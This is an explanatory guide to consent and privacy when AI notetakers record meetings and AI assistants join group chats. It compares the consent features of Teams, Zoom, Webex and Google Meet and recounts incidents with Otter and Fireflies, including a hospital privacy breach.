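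"Auto consent" is a misleading label for someone Teams never asked for consent. If Eve heard an announcement and stayed on, Ana could argue that Eve consented by staying, but the log entry would not support that argument. A company that relies on these logs should read "auto consent" as "not asked" and look for other evidence of consent.

Teams now has a better way to ask people who dial in to meetings for consent. Callers who want to speak press 1 on the keypad to agree, or 2 to refuse and stay muted. Someone who refused can press *6 later if they want to speak. An administrator has to enable this with PowerShell, a command-line tool, so smaller companies may not know it exists. According to Microsoft, Teams desk phones and conference phones can show the prompt themselves.

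Webex has a similar gap. It doesn't require agreement from people who join by phone, from a meeting-room device or with an older version of the software, and phone callers hear only the audio announcement. One meeting-room device may serve eight people, so a host should ask the room aloud even when the software shows that everyone has agreed.

### Gates at the entrance

The newest agreement feature in Teams lets administrators write terms, such as a recording notice or rules on AI, that people must accept before they can join a meeting (Microsoft, 2026). Organisers and outside guests must accept them too, and Teams logs each acceptance. The feature is off by default. It was due to reach most organisations by mid-November 2026 and the last US government customers by mid-December.

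Asking for agreement before people join avoids interrupting anyone, and it includes people who plan only to listen. But anyone who refuses can't attend at all. The terms may also be the same for every meeting the policy covers, and accepting "this meeting may use AI" is weak evidence of agreement to the particular notetaker running today.

Zoom's gate has been in use since January 26, 2026, according to *Inherited capture* (2026), a training note that relies on universities' accounts because Zoom's support page didn't mention it. Those accounts differ. SJU's *Zoom AI Companion FAQ* tells participants to agree or leave, but adds that those who ignore the message can stay with their microphone and camera off. On a computer the message disappears after 90 seconds, so someone who was away when it appeared may return unable to speak. At UC Davis, Zoom removes a person who declines, and they have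 to rejoin.

Google's version isn't generally available yet. Google's *Require explicit consent for Take Notes with Gemini, recordings, and transcripts* (2026) announced it on May 5, but on June 17 Google paused the release to improve the feature and said it expected to resume within weeks. The release was still paused in late July, and the announcement still carries the June message. Administrators who read about the setting in Google's help pages should check that their own console has it before promising anyone a consent prompt.

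| Gate | Default | What happens to someone who says no |
|---|---|---|
| Teams, for recording and Copilot | Off | Can watch and listen |
| Teams, terms before joining | Off | Can't join |
| Webex | Off | Can listen, but can't speak, share or use the chat |
| Zoom AI Companion | On at several US colleges | Has to leave, or can stay without speaking |
| Google Meet | Off, and release paused | Has to leave, or can stay by stopping the notes |

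Google lets the administrator choose what happens when someone declines. Under the stricter setting, Google removes them from the meeting. Under the other, they can stay if they stop the recording, transcript or notes for everyone. The second setting gives an outside guest more power than any other gate in the table, but a guest who uses it will be the one who turned off everyone's notes.

### When someone says no

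With the other gates, a person who refuses can't speak unless the host turns the AI off, so their freedom to refuse depends mostly on the host. UC San Diego's *Zoom AI Companion* requires hosts of administrative meetings to put a notice at the top of the calendar invitation, give people a meaningful chance to object before the AI starts, and remind them at the beginning. If anyone objects, the host must turn the AI off. Objectors don't have to give a reason, and during the meeting they can use a button in Zoom to ask the host to turn it off. UC Davis has a similar rule and accepts objections by chat or email.

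Stopping the AI gives people the most freedom because the objector can still take full part in the meeting. But everyone who wanted the notes loses them, and some people may need them. One professional in the Houtti interviews valued recordings because they help colleagues with cognitive disabilities, who may struggle to follow in real time. In classes, UC San Diego makes an exception to its rule for an authorised disability accommodation. At work, a human note-taker will often suit both the objector and the people who need notes.

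Before removing the AI, a host can ask the objector privately whether they would accept it on different terms, as long as it is clear that they don't have to explain. A colleague may accept a summary but not a stored transcript, or may object only to the vendor training on their voice. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking about each use separately for recordings of children's emergency care. Within 48 hours, the hospital would ask the family about uses such as staff training or developing algorithms, and the strictest option would apply until they answered. A meeting host can ask about each use before the meeting.

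Taking notes by hand protects the objector equally well, but somebody has to do it. Baeuerle, Radyschevski and Pado (2025), in *AutoMeet*, asked automotive engineers why meetings went without minutes. Lack of time was the most common answer, given by 14 people, and eight said it was hard to write and take part at once. Ana should take the notes herself or choose someone with little to say that day. Giving the job to Ben because he objected would punish him. A list of decisions and tasks, with a name and date beside each task, is usually enough.

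Leaving out only one person's speech works poorly. In Teams, that person has to stay silent, which is useless if Ben is on the call to give his opinion. Ana's bot can't skip his voice either. She could pause it whenever he talks, and UC San Diego requires hosts to turn the AI off on request while someone presents or asks questions. But every pause draws attention to him, and other people may repeat what he said after the bot restarts. Deleting his remarks afterwards is worse, because the vendor has already received them.

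Splitting the agenda works well when someone objects to having the AI on for a particular topic. The group can discuss salaries with the AI off and the project timetable with it on, and nobody has to say who was uncomfortable. The sensitive part should come first, before the AI starts, because a host who plans to pause it later may forget. For some subjects, the AI should be off even if nobody objects. UC Davis tells staff not to use Zoom's AI at all in meetings about personnel, recruitment or other confidential matters.

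Letting the person leave is the weakest option. It suits a public webinar, where someone can read the slides later. In a team meeting, a person who leaves loses their say in the decision, and everyone sees them go. UC San Diego says that refusing to take part in a meeting with AI shouldn't lead to adverse employment action. That protects people from formal punishment, but they still miss the conversation, and a manager may still privately think they are difficult.

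### When the person asking is the boss

If Ben is Ana's client, he can refuse with little risk because she wants his business. If Chloe reports to Ana, she may take the same polite question as an instruction, which is why European regulators doubt that employees can consent freely. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Eleni Kosta's view that consent remains free under positive pressure but not under negative pressure, and gives a discount as an example of positive pressure. Offering everyone a copy of the notes would also be positive pressure, while hinting that only people with something to hide object to the notes would be negative pressure.

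A manager can't remove the power imbalance, but can make refusing easier. If the AI stays off unless everyone has agreed in advance, nobody has to interrupt the meeting to object. Someone with no authority over the team can collect the answers and tell the manager only whether everyone agreed. In a one-to-one meeting, the manager would still know who refused, so a manager should probably not ask to record one with a direct report unless the employee suggests it.

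Employees can also negotiate as a group. In Germany and France, staff have works councils, elected bodies that employers must consult on certain matters. The trade publication Reworked warns that introducing AI transcription without consulting the council could break the rules even before anyone records a meeting. A council can bargain over who sees transcripts and whether managers may use them in appraisals, which a junior employee would struggle to do at the start of a call.

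### Whether people speak as freely

People who agree to an AI notetaker may still change what they say once it is on. The evidence for this is limited, since most of it concerns ordinary recording or comes from other settings, and no study described here compares the same team's meetings with and without an AI notetaker.

The Houtti interviews give the most detail about meetings. The researchers recruited their 22 participants through personal and professional contacts, then added a second round to include more people from under-represented minorities. Many participants felt more self-conscious in recorded meetings because the recording was permanent, and the most common response was to turn off the camera. One Black woman in a mostly white workplace also changed her displayed name, partly because organisations kept using her image to look diverse. A woman who had a severe speech impediment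 as a child disliked any recording of her voice, but couldn't avoid it when she had to present.

Some participants typed in the chat to stay off the recording. That may no longer work, since Zoom's AI summary can draw on the chat. Several also assumed that nobody would watch the recordings, but changed their behaviour anyway. Reading an AI summary is much easier than watching an hour of video, so people are more likely to do it.

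This kind of study is good for learning how people react and why, but it can't show how common the reactions are. All 22 interviewees described their own behaviour from memory, and the researchers had told them the subject was bias, which may have brought bad experiences to mind. The interviews also predate the spread of AI notetakers. People may worry less about a text summary that doesn't show their face, or more about a transcript that anyone can search.

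The *AutoMeet* survey found much more acceptance. Engineers from several automotive research and development departments heard about a system that summarizes recordings and could try it on real meetings. Forty-two people replied, and 41 of them rated their willingness to let colleagues record their meetings on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no). The average was 1.59 and the median was 1. The question included a promise that the company would delete the recording after processing and use it for nothing else, which many commercial notetakers don't offer.

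When asked for reasons against recording, 12 people named personal or confidential data. Four said it would inhibit open discussion and creative ideas, and four said it would preserve statements people hadn't meant to be permanent. So a few people expected to hold back, even though most of the group said yes. Of four privacy features, respondents cared most about being able to start and stop the recording easily, which scored 1.76 on a scale where 1 was most important. Deleting it afterwards scored 2.58. The sample is small and comes from one industry, and answering a survey about a prototype is different from refusing one's own manager. Two of the three researchers worked for Bosch, a large car-parts supplier.

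*Who Is in the Room?* is sometimes relevant to meetings, but it is a position paper with no participants of its own. De Masi and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of physicians opposed recording consultations, mainly for fear of lawsuits. They also cite research in which clinicians cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour when someone was watching and 1.48 times when nobody was. That large effect shows people doing more of what the rules require, but not that they would hide a doubt or soften a criticism, which is the worry in a meeting. A review of camera studies that they cite found a smaller effect from cameras than from human observers.

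The clearest description of self-censorship comes from *I, Robot?* (2025), which includes a seven-month diary by an author who communicates through a speech device and logged their own words to personalise its AI. Within two weeks, they noticed that they were avoiding certain words and phrases. When they wanted to complain to a friend about a neighbour, they went back to an old notes app that kept no log. A single diary can't show how typical this is, and a log of everything a person says is more intrusive than notes from one meeting. But the diary does show that a person can self-censor even when they chose the logging and control it.

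People often agree despite being worried. *REMORA* (2026) surveyed 50 people about a voice assistant that listens to conversations, with consent, to help its user remember them. Thirty-two said yes or maybe, and 46 were at least slightly concerned about privacy. A host shouldn't assume that everyone who agrees is comfortable.

Other findings point the opposite way, or make the effect harder to measure. ASAE's *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings* (2026) notes that some qualitative studies suggest recording has a chilling effect, but that video calls are tiring and make people monitor themselves even without recording. A researcher who compares a recorded video call with a chat in the corridor could therefore blame the recording for an effect of the camera. Fortune (2026) reports a study by the notetaking company Read AI and the organisational behaviour expert Rebecca Hinds, which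 found that junior staff spoke nearly as much as managers in recorded meetings. Read AI has an obvious interest in that result. Teams that are already relaxed may also be the most willing to record, and speaking time doesn't measure what people chose not to say.

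## People who join late, leave early or stay on after the meeting

Suppose everyone on Ana's call agrees to her AI notetaker at the start. They are agreeing to talk in front of it with the people who are there at that moment. Farid joins twenty minutes later, Ben leaves at minute 45 and Ana herself leaves at minute 55. After each change, the conversation is no longer quite the one they agreed to, so somebody has to repeat the notice and ask for consent again whenever someone joins or leaves.

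The table gives a recommended rule for each kind of change. Current products follow only some of these rules, and the host has to carry out any that the software can't.

| Event | What should happen | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Capture starts or restarts | Give the notice aloud and on screen, and wait for answers before recording | Phone callers see no banner, and people who asked for a pause need to know that it is over |
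| Someone joins late | Tell them before they speak, and say how long the AI has been on. Keep the catch-up summary from them unless the earlier speakers agreed to share it | They missed the first notice, and the others were speaking to a smaller group |
| Someone leaves | Note the time, and send them only the part they attended | The later talk wasn't meant for them and may be about them |
| Someone returns | Remind them that the AI is on, and ask again if anything has changed | Someone may have switched it on, or added a second tool, while they were away |
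| The account holder leaves | Stop the AI, unless someone who is staying takes it over and the rest agree | The account holder's consent no longer covers the conversation, and the people left may be unable to stop the AI |
| The host changes | Tell the new host what is running, who will get the record and how to stop it | The new host may not know that the AI is on |
| Breakout rooms open | Keep the AI off in each room until the people there agree | Each room is a separate conversation with its own roster |
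| The meeting ends | Stop the AI at the goodbyes, and check the recipients before sending anything | Some people stay on to talk after the others have gone |

### Telling late arrivals

Built-in assistants are fairly good at notifying people who join late. According to Stanford University's IT staff, anyone who joins a Zoom meeting while its AI is on gets a prompt and has to click OK or leave. Zoom's ordinary recording works similarly, according to Queens College's *Enabling the Recording Disclaimer*, and a usage report shows the consent data afterwards.

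If an administrator has turned on the Teams consent gate, Farid could listen for a while before deciding whether to agree and speak. Webex's *Explicit consent in meetings* lists recordings, transcripts and the AI assistant as features that need consent, and a pop-up appears whenever someone turns one of them on. A person who agreed to a recording at the start may therefore be asked again when someone starts the assistant.

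These notices cover the platforms' own tools. Ana's outside bot triggers none of them, so Farid would see only another name in the participant list. She has to tell him herself, before he says anything of substance:

> Hi Farid. Before you start, ExampleNotes has been recording since the beginning. All six of us will get the summary, and ExampleNotes deletes everything after 30 days. Are you happy for it to stay on?

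If Farid says no, Ana can stop the bot and keep the first twenty minutes, because he wasn't there and the others had agreed. In a meeting of forty people, greeting each latecomer like this would be impractical. The host has to rely mainly on the platform's pre-join notice, with a spoken reminder when the agenda moves on. That is a good reason to use a built-in assistant for large meetings, since an outside bot can't put its own notice on the pre-join screen.

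### What a catch-up summary reveals

An AI that has been listening since the start can tell late arrivals what they missed. In Teams, anyone who joins more than five minutes late while Copilot is active gets an offer to catch up, according to Microsoft. The exchange with Copilot is private, and Microsoft suggests asking, for example, how a named participant responded to a proposal. Zoom has ready-made questions that include "Catch me up" and "Was my name mentioned?", according to Stanford's staff.

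Suppose Ana and the other four spend the first ten minutes of the call discussing whether Farid should stay on the project. If Ana were using Zoom's built-in AI, Farid could join at minute 20, choose the second question and learn about the discussion without anyone on the call telling him or necessarily knowing he had asked. Before these tools, latecomers relied on a colleague to fill them in, and the colleague could leave things out.

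People can accidentally let latecomers see what was said before they joined. On Zoom's user forum, maxmag (2025) described turning on the AI while chatting with a colleague before a meeting. When the poster's team tested it, people who joined later could get a summary of everything the others had said in the previous ten minutes. A later reply advised starting the AI only once everybody was present, or letting only the host see the summary. The first option is hard to follow if the host's account starts the AI automatically.

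Minnesota State University, Mankato's *Enabling or Disabling the Ability to Ask AI Companion Questions* lists three Zoom settings for who can question the AI. Everyone can ask about the whole discussion, everyone can ask only about what was said after they joined, or only hosts can ask. The second setting protects earlier speakers but prevents latecomers, the people most likely to want the feature, from using it to catch up. It is the right default for calls with clients or other outsiders. A team that works together every day may prefer the first, as long as the opening notice mentions that latecomers will be able to read a summary.

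None of the three Copilot settings Microsoft describes for Teams is equivalent to the second choice. The organiser can allow Copilot during and after the meeting, allow it only during the meeting, or turn it off, which also disables recording and transcription. Allowing it only during the meeting doesn't help here, because that is when late arrivals use the summary. Outside guests are unlikely to get the summary, because Copilot doesn't work in meetings hosted by another organisation. A group chat raises the same problem if new members can read old messages or ask the AI about them.

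### People who leave early

When Ben leaves at minute 45, his words stay in the record. Removing them would make the replies hard to follow, and the vendor already has the audio. Whether he gets a copy, and how much of the meeting it covers, can still change.

The main products decide this from lists that ignore how long anyone stayed:

- Google Meet goes by the calendar invitation. An outside guest who isn't a recipient can still see on the calendar event that a notes document exists, according to Google.
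- Zoom also follows the invitation. Caltech's IT staff say that people who join through a link without an invitation don't receive the summary.
- In a private Teams meeting, invited people and attendees can view the recording, but outsiders can do so only if someone shares it with them, according to Microsoft.
- Otter can share automatically with everyone on the event. The Washington Post's *AI assistants are blabbing our embarrassing work secrets* (2024) warns that each of them then gets the whole conversation, including the parts they missed.

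So Ben gets either the transcript of all seventy minutes or nothing. The full transcript would let him read twenty-five minutes in which the others believed he had gone, but without it he can't check the summary's account of what he said.

A better default would be to send Ben the transcript up to minute 45. Transcripts usually have timestamps, so they are easy to cut. A summary is harder to divide because it mixes the whole meeting, but the software could write a second one from the part he attended. More simply, The Washington Post suggests asking the organiser whether people who left halfway should get the full transcript. Hatim Rahman, who studies AI and work at Northwestern University, told the newspaper that users could reasonably assume the AI already leaves out what was said after someone left. Until products do so, the host can limit automatic sharing to the hosts and send Ben his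 part by hand.

### When the account holder or host leaves

A notetaker bot may stay in a meeting after the person who sent it leaves. Recall.ai, which supplies meeting bots to other software companies, documents when its bots leave in *Automatic leaving behavior*. By default, a bot leaves two seconds after it is left alone. It also leaves after an hour of unbroken silence, or after about ten minutes in which all the other participants seem to be bots. The last rule matters when two guests each bring a notetaker, because neither bot is alone once the people have gone. The listed rules don't make a bot leave when the person who sent it does, although a notetaking company could build that rule itself.

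With those defaults, Ana's bot would stay until Chloe, Dieter, Eve and Farid had all left. Pausing the recording is not a safe substitute for removing the bot. According to Recall.ai's *Detecting Other Bots & Automatically Leaving*, a pause freezes most of the timers, so the bot may stay in the meeting until someone resumes the recording.

Teams' own recording also continues when the person who started it leaves. Microsoft says it stops once everyone has left, and that if somebody forgets to hang up, it ends and restarts every four hours until they do. People from other organisations can't switch it off. If Ana had used Teams to record and the other five worked elsewhere, the people still on the call after minute 55 could have ended the recording only by all hanging up.

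So Ana should either stop the AI before she goes or hand it over properly. If Ana makes Chloe the host, Chloe gets the controls for the platform's own AI, but Ana still has to tell her that the AI is running and ask the others whether they want it to continue. If the AI is an outside bot, the record goes to Ana's account, so Chloe can remove the bot from the meeting but can't delete what it has captured.

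According to Fortune, some organisations give hosts a "kill switch" for conversations that turn sensitive. Microsoft has announced a similar control in *Copilot Chat for Teams Chats, Channels, Calling, and Meetings*. It stops Teams from processing any speech, which ends recording and transcription and turns off Facilitator. It would work well for the last fifteen minutes of a call, but someone would still have to remove a bot like Ana's separately.

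Stanford's staff say that participants can't question Zoom's AI in breakout rooms, but an app on a participant's own laptop still works there. A notice in the main meeting doesn't tell people in a breakout room whether one of them is recording, so they should ask each other. People who return after a dropped connection or a break need only a short reminder, unless someone has switched on another tool in the meantime.

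### The example call in person-minutes

The following hypothetical example adds up the minutes each person spent on the call while the bot was running. It assumes that the only notice is one on-screen banner at minute 0, that everyone on video at that moment reads it, and that nobody has agreed to let the recording continue without Ana.

| Person | Minutes captured | Of these, without having seen the banner | Of these, after Ana left |
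|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 70 | 0 | 15 |
| Dieter | 70 | 0 | 15 |
| Eve | 70 | 70 | 15 |
| Farid | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| Total | 360 | 120 | 60 |

Eve, who is on the phone, and Farid, who hasn't arrived, don't see the banner. Together they account for a third of the 360 person-minutes. The bot stays after Ana leaves, which accounts for 60 person-minutes that nobody agreed to. Eve and Farid's share already includes 30 of those, so the two gaps together cover 150 person-minutes, or about 42% of the total.

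Three rules from the first table close these gaps. If the bot leaves with Ana, the total captured falls to 300 and the uncovered part to 90, which is 55 for Eve and 35 for Farid. A spoken notice when capture starts removes Eve's share, and telling Farid when he arrives removes his. A time limit on recording, which Recall.ai lets developers set, would be a weaker substitute for having the bot leave with Ana, because with a 60-minute limit it would still capture four people for five minutes after she left.

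Counting person-minutes gives every minute equal weight, which understates the risk at the end of a call. The minutes after Ana leaves are only a sixth of the total, but people are most likely to speak carelessly once they think the meeting is over. In both incidents below, the damage came from this part of the conversation.

### Conversations after the guest has gone

In September 2024, Otter recorded a Zoom call between an engineer named Alex Bilzerian and a venture capital firm, then automatically emailed him the transcript. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote on X that it included "hours of their private conversations afterward". He told The Washington Post that the investors had discussed their firm's strategic failures and "cooked metrics". He said they apologised profusely when he told them, but he dropped the deal.

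Nearly all of this comes from Bilzerian, who wouldn't name the firm. Otter did not dispute his account, but replied that users control how they share conversations and could have turned automatic sharing off or limited it to their own workspace. A later retelling, UC Today's *When the Meeting Ended, Otter Kept Listening* (2026), adds that the email went to everyone on the invitation. It also says the email arrived a few minutes after the call, which is hard to reconcile with a transcript that contained hours of conversation after the call.

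The investors mishandled both Bilzerian's departure and the end of the meeting, and Otter's answer addresses only his departure. If sharing had been turned off, he would not have received the transcript, but Otter would still have recorded and stored the private conversation.

A lawsuit in New Jersey alleges almost the same sequence, but with a dismissed employee instead of a guest. The plaintiff, Waninger, was an environmental scientist at Marathon Engineering & Environmental Services. According to The Employer Handbook's *That Time an AI Note-Taker Turned a Termination Call*, three company representatives joined a video meeting with her on February 3, 2025, and an administrator had set the notetaker Fireflies to record it. They told her that the job wasn't working out, and after she left the call, the managers stayed on to discuss her replacement. Parker Poe's *Your AI Notetaker Is Still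 Listening* (2026) attributes the most damaging remark to the director of engineering, who said the company should look for "a relatively strapping young man".

Fireflies then emailed Waninger a link to the transcript, as the company had set it up to do. According to Clifford Chance, she sued on August 12, 2026, under New Jersey's discrimination law, alleging that the company dismissed her because of her gender. No court has yet tested her allegations.

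Here too, nobody stopped the AI when the person it was recording left, and the transcript went out without anyone checking the recipient list. Stopping Fireflies would have kept the remark out of Waninger's inbox, but the mistake helped her, since without the transcript she might never have known what the managers said. Switching the notetaker off sooner would solve an employer's privacy problem, but it wouldn't make a decision based on gender lawful.

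Rules based on the participant list can't keep every aside out of a transcript. Isaac Naor, a software designer, told The Washington Post that he had received an Otter transcript containing remarks the other participant made about him while she was muted. Otter's meeting bot records only the meeting's audio, so it can't pick up a muted speaker, but when a user presses record manually, Otter also records from the microphone. The other participant had stopped taking part in the conversation while still on the call, which no platform can detect. To know whether her remarks could be recorded, she would have needed to know which kind of recording was running.

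### The notetaker that attended hospital rounds

A notetaker can also stay in a meeting series long after its owner has left the organisation. The best record of such a case is the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to a hospital that bases its account of events on what the hospital reported.

A physician left a hospital in June 2023. In September 2024 he installed Otter on his own device, giving it access to his personal calendar, which still held an invitation to the hospital's hepatology rounds, where doctors discuss patients with liver disease. On September 23, Otter followed the meeting link, joined and recorded the meeting without notice. The hospital found out only when Otter emailed the participants a summary and access to the transcript.

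The transcript included the names, diagnoses and treatment of the seven patients the doctors had discussed. The hospital asked all 65 people on the recipient list to delete the email. Fifty-three replied that they had done so or had never received it, and the other twelve appeared to have left the hospital. On December 17, twelve weeks after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach to the regulator and wrote to the five patients who were still alive.

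According to the letter, the physician had used his personal email address for the meeting, against hospital policy, and the organiser never took him off the invitation. Scassa points out in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the hospital had deactivated his work email account, but this didn't affect an invitation sent to his personal address. Nobody treated his departure as a reason to update the roster of a recurring meeting. This seemed harmless for fifteen months, until he installed software that acted on old invitations.

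Nobody acted on the bot's arrival either. The hospital's revised policy tells staff to check the participant list and remove unapproved AI tools before they discuss patients. The regulator went further and recommended a compulsory lobby for every virtual meeting about patients, where the host approves each person. It also asked for an audit of how the hospital removes departing staff, including from calendar invitations. These measures address the cause better than the hospital's new firewall, which blocks staff from using Otter on site, because the physician no longer worked there and an outside bot normally joins from its vendor's servers.

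The hospital also had trouble getting the recording deleted. It told the physician to ask Otter to delete it, since the account was his, but he didn't respond. The regulator said the hospital should have made the request itself, because it was responsible for the patients' information. The regulator recommended making that the standard procedure after any similar breach.

### Finding forgotten bots

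The uninvited Otter at Carleton College was probably a milder case of the same thing. Vosburg, a technologist at the college, explains that anyone who once connected Otter to their calendar may still be sending it to meetings, even if they stopped using it long ago. He couldn't reproduce the faculty member's experience exactly. In his tests, the bot announced itself, appeared in the participant list and needed the host's permission to enter. Otter's browser extension and website could record a meeting without alerting the others, but only after he pressed record or turned on automatic recording. He concluded that somebody had probably made a choice and forgotten it.

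His tests support the Ontario regulator's advice about lobbies, at least for bots that join as attendees. Requiring approval to enter seemed to block Otter in Google Meet until the host let it in. An ejected bot will try to join the next meeting on its owner's calendar unless the owner turns off automatic joining, revokes Otter's access to the calendar or removes the browser extension.

An organisation can't rely on former staff to do that. When someone leaves, it should search its recurring meetings for every address the person used, including personal ones, and remove them all. For meetings about patients, personnel or clients, it should also replace the link. A new link shuts out anyone who kept the old one, as well as bots whose owners nobody remembers.

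## AI assistants in group chats

Suppose that after the call, Ana sets up a group chat so the six of them can keep working on the project. The call lasted seventy minutes, but the chat may run for years without a clear end, so there is no obvious moment to switch an AI off. Old messages also stay in the chat, so if Ana adds an assistant next March, it may be able to read what Dieter wrote in December, when no AI was there. Ben may have changed jobs and left the chat by then, and people who join later may never see her notice because it has scrolled off the screen.

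Informing people and getting their answers is easier in a group chat than on a call, because everyone, including Eve, can read a written notice and take a day to answer. But recording law is less likely to help someone who objects afterwards, since California courts generally presume that typed messages aren't confidential. Members of a chat therefore depend heavily on how the product works.

### Every message, or only those addressed to the AI

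An assistant that reads every message can answer "which hotel did we pick?" without anyone repeating the discussion, and it can correct a wrong date that nobody else noticed. An assistant that receives only the messages addressed to it is less useful, but members decide which messages to share with it and can otherwise talk among themselves as before.

Telegram's bots are programs that outside developers run inside its chats, and by default they see only some of a group's messages. In this default setting, which Telegram calls privacy mode, a bot receives commands meant for it, replies to its messages, a few similar items, and service messages, the automatic notices that appear when, for example, somebody joins. Members can check the setting in the member list. If a developer turns privacy mode off, the bot must be added to the group again before the change takes effect, so it can't quietly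 start reading more in a group it is already in. The exception is a bot that is an administrator, which always receives everything. A group's owner might make a bot an administrator for an unrelated reason, such as letting it delete spam.

Slack and Teams give developers a similar choice. An app can receive only the messages that mention it, or ask for permission to receive all messages in a channel.

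| Assistant | What reaches it | What other members can see |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram bot, by default | Commands, replies to it, service messages | The bot and its privacy setting |
| Telegram bot as administrator | Every message | The bot |
| Telegram guest bot | The message that tags it, and the message that one replies to | The tag and the answer |
| Meta AI, tagged in WhatsApp | Messages that tag it or that someone shares with it | The question and the answer |
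| WhatsApp message summary | One reader's unread messages | Nothing |
| ChatGPT task that follows a Slack channel | New messages in the channel | ChatGPT in the channel |
| ChatGPT on one member's Mac | Conversations in Apple's Messages app | No extra member |
| ChatGPT group chat | Every message | They are using ChatGPT itself |

An AI assistant that replies only when someone mentions it could still process every message in a group chat. The AI bots in Wavelength, a messaging app that Gruber (2025) advised, replied only when mentioned. Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, liked OpenAI's decision to build group chats into ChatGPT instead of putting a bot in an ordinary messaging app, because people then know for certain which of their chats an AI is reading.

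WhatsApp's encryption lets only the people in a chat read the messages they send each other. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) points out that this protection doesn't cover messages to Meta AI, and that Meta may use those messages for training. According to the Indian fact-checking site Factly, WhatsApp's help pages state that Meta can read only the group messages that tag the assistant or that someone deliberately shares with it. It is unclear whether tagging still works in groups. The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026) reported in September that some users no longer got a reply when they tagged the assistant, and that WhatsApp had not confirmed any change.

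An assistant can also read every message in a group chat without sending them all to a vendor. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGPT*, built a prototype in which two small language models handle each new message first. One decides whether the assistant should stay silent or make one of five kinds of contribution, such as correcting a fact or calming an argument. The other looks for personal details and rewrites the message in more general terms. A large cloud model receives the conversation only when the assistant is going to speak, and only in the rewritten version. The researchers say this uses as little as a third of the tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) that comparable systems need.

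Another language model rated the quality of GroupGPT's replies at 4.72 out of 5, but that score doesn't measure how well the system hides personal details. The rewriting model looks at each message separately, so it could miss a detail that identifies someone only in combination with an earlier message. GroupGPT changes only what the cloud model receives. Software reads all the original messages, so members would still need a notice.

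### Messages from before the assistant arrived

An assistant is much more useful in a project chat if it can read earlier messages, because most questions there are about something the group has already discussed. The argument against giving it access is that the people who wrote those messages didn't know an AI would read them, and some may have left and can't object. On Slack, an app with permission to read a channel's history can retrieve messages from before anyone added it, so a notice that describes only what the AI will do from now on would be misleading.

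Ana could instead leave the old chat alone and open a new one with the assistant in it. She can let the others check a list of the decisions so far, then paste it in. This takes some work and splits the discussion between two chats, but it doesn't give the assistant access to anyone's old messages.

Telegram's guest bots come closest to starting with no knowledge of the chat. Since May 2026, members have been able to tag a bot that isn't in their chat and get an answer there, according to Telegram's announcement, *Guest AI Bots, Bot-to-Bot Chats, Chat Automation, Custom AI Styles*. The bot can't see the chat's history or who is in it. The announcement says it receives only the message that tags it and any replies to that message. Telegram's developer documentation adds that if the tagging message is itself a reply, the bot also receives the message being replied to.

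So Chloe could reply to something Dieter wrote last year with "@examplebot, is this right?", and his words would go to a developer he has never heard of. Nobody would have asked him, and he wouldn't see the bot in the member list. The developer would get one message rather than the whole history, but it may be the one Dieter would least like to share. According to Telegram's *Guest mode for bots*, guest bots don't work in secret chats or in groups with content protection turned on, so a group's owner can turn on content protection to keep them out.

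WhatsApp's summaries raise a milder version of the problem. Members can have Meta AI summarise the messages they haven't read, and WhatsApp marks the summary "visible only to you" (Kumar, 2025, *WhatsApp is using Meta AI to read your group chats*). If Chloe requests a summary of a chat with Dieter, his messages pass through Meta's servers and he isn't told. WhatsApp says its Private Processing system prevents both Meta and WhatsApp from reading them, and EFF notes that Meta has published two audits of the system and its response to the problems they found. If the system works as described, Dieter loses little privacy, because Chloe could already read everything in the summary.

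### Who can add an AI

Letting any member add an assistant is convenient, and its defenders fairly point out that any member could already paste the chat into an AI. Requiring everyone's agreement respects people who joined to talk to each other, but one person who never answers can block it, and a group of two hundred is unlikely to agree unanimously. Researchers have obtained unanimous consent on a smaller scale. Shen and colleagues trained and tested GroupGPT on messages from nearly 50 real group chats, which 30 volunteers collected only after every member of each group had explicitly consented.

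WhatsApp's *Introducing Advanced Chat Privacy* (2025) announced a setting that stops everyone in a chat from using the chat's messages for AI features, exporting the chat or automatically downloading its photos and videos. The setting is off by default. Any member can veto these uses by turning it on, but any other member can turn it off again. EFF explains that an administrator can prevent this by disabling members' permission to edit group settings. A two-person chat has no administrator, so each person has to trust the other to leave the setting on. WhatsApp posts a notice in the chat whenever someone changes the setting.

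A viral post caused some alarm by falsely claiming that Meta's AI could read the private conversations of anyone who didn't turn the setting on. The actual risk is much narrower. If the setting is off, another member may tag the assistant or ask it for a summary.

No group setting can stop every tool that runs on a member's device. EFF notes that people can always take screenshots. Since August 2026, a plugin for ChatGPT's Mac app has been able to read and search its user's iMessage and text conversations and send messages for them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes. This is the written equivalent of device-side capture because nothing joins the group. The others will know Farid is using the plugin only if he tells them.

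Participants may see that an AI has joined a group chat without knowing what it is doing with their messages or for whom. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* describe tasks that run whenever a Slack channel receives a new message, for example to draft next steps after a client gives feedback. Someone first has to add ChatGPT to the channel, which makes it visible, but the task belongs to one user, so colleagues may not know about it.

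For most groups, the best rule is that whoever wants the assistant announces it a few days ahead and adds it only if nobody objects. Ana could write:

> On Monday 8 March I'd like to add ExampleBot to this chat. It will read every new message, but nothing from before that date. It deletes messages after 30 days and doesn't use them to train AI. If you'd rather not have it, you can message me privately by Sunday, and I won't add it or say who objected.

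The notice needs a date because "from today" will be unclear to people who read it months later. Ana should pin it so that new members can find it. WhatsApp recently began letting people pin messages for longer, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp launches four updates to help users catch up in groups* (2026). She should also send it directly to anyone who joins, since they may never look at the pinned messages. In a group of six, she should wait for six answers, but in a large public group, treating silence as agreement is probably the only workable option.

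### What the assistant remembers

Many assistants store facts about their users and bring them up in later conversations. In a group, that memory can belong to each person or to the group as a whole.

Remembering details about each person makes the assistant more helpful. If it knows Eve is vegetarian, it won't suggest a steakhouse. But it could reveal to the whole group something it learned about Eve in private. Something Ben said in the group could also turn up in another member's private chat or in a group he doesn't belong to.

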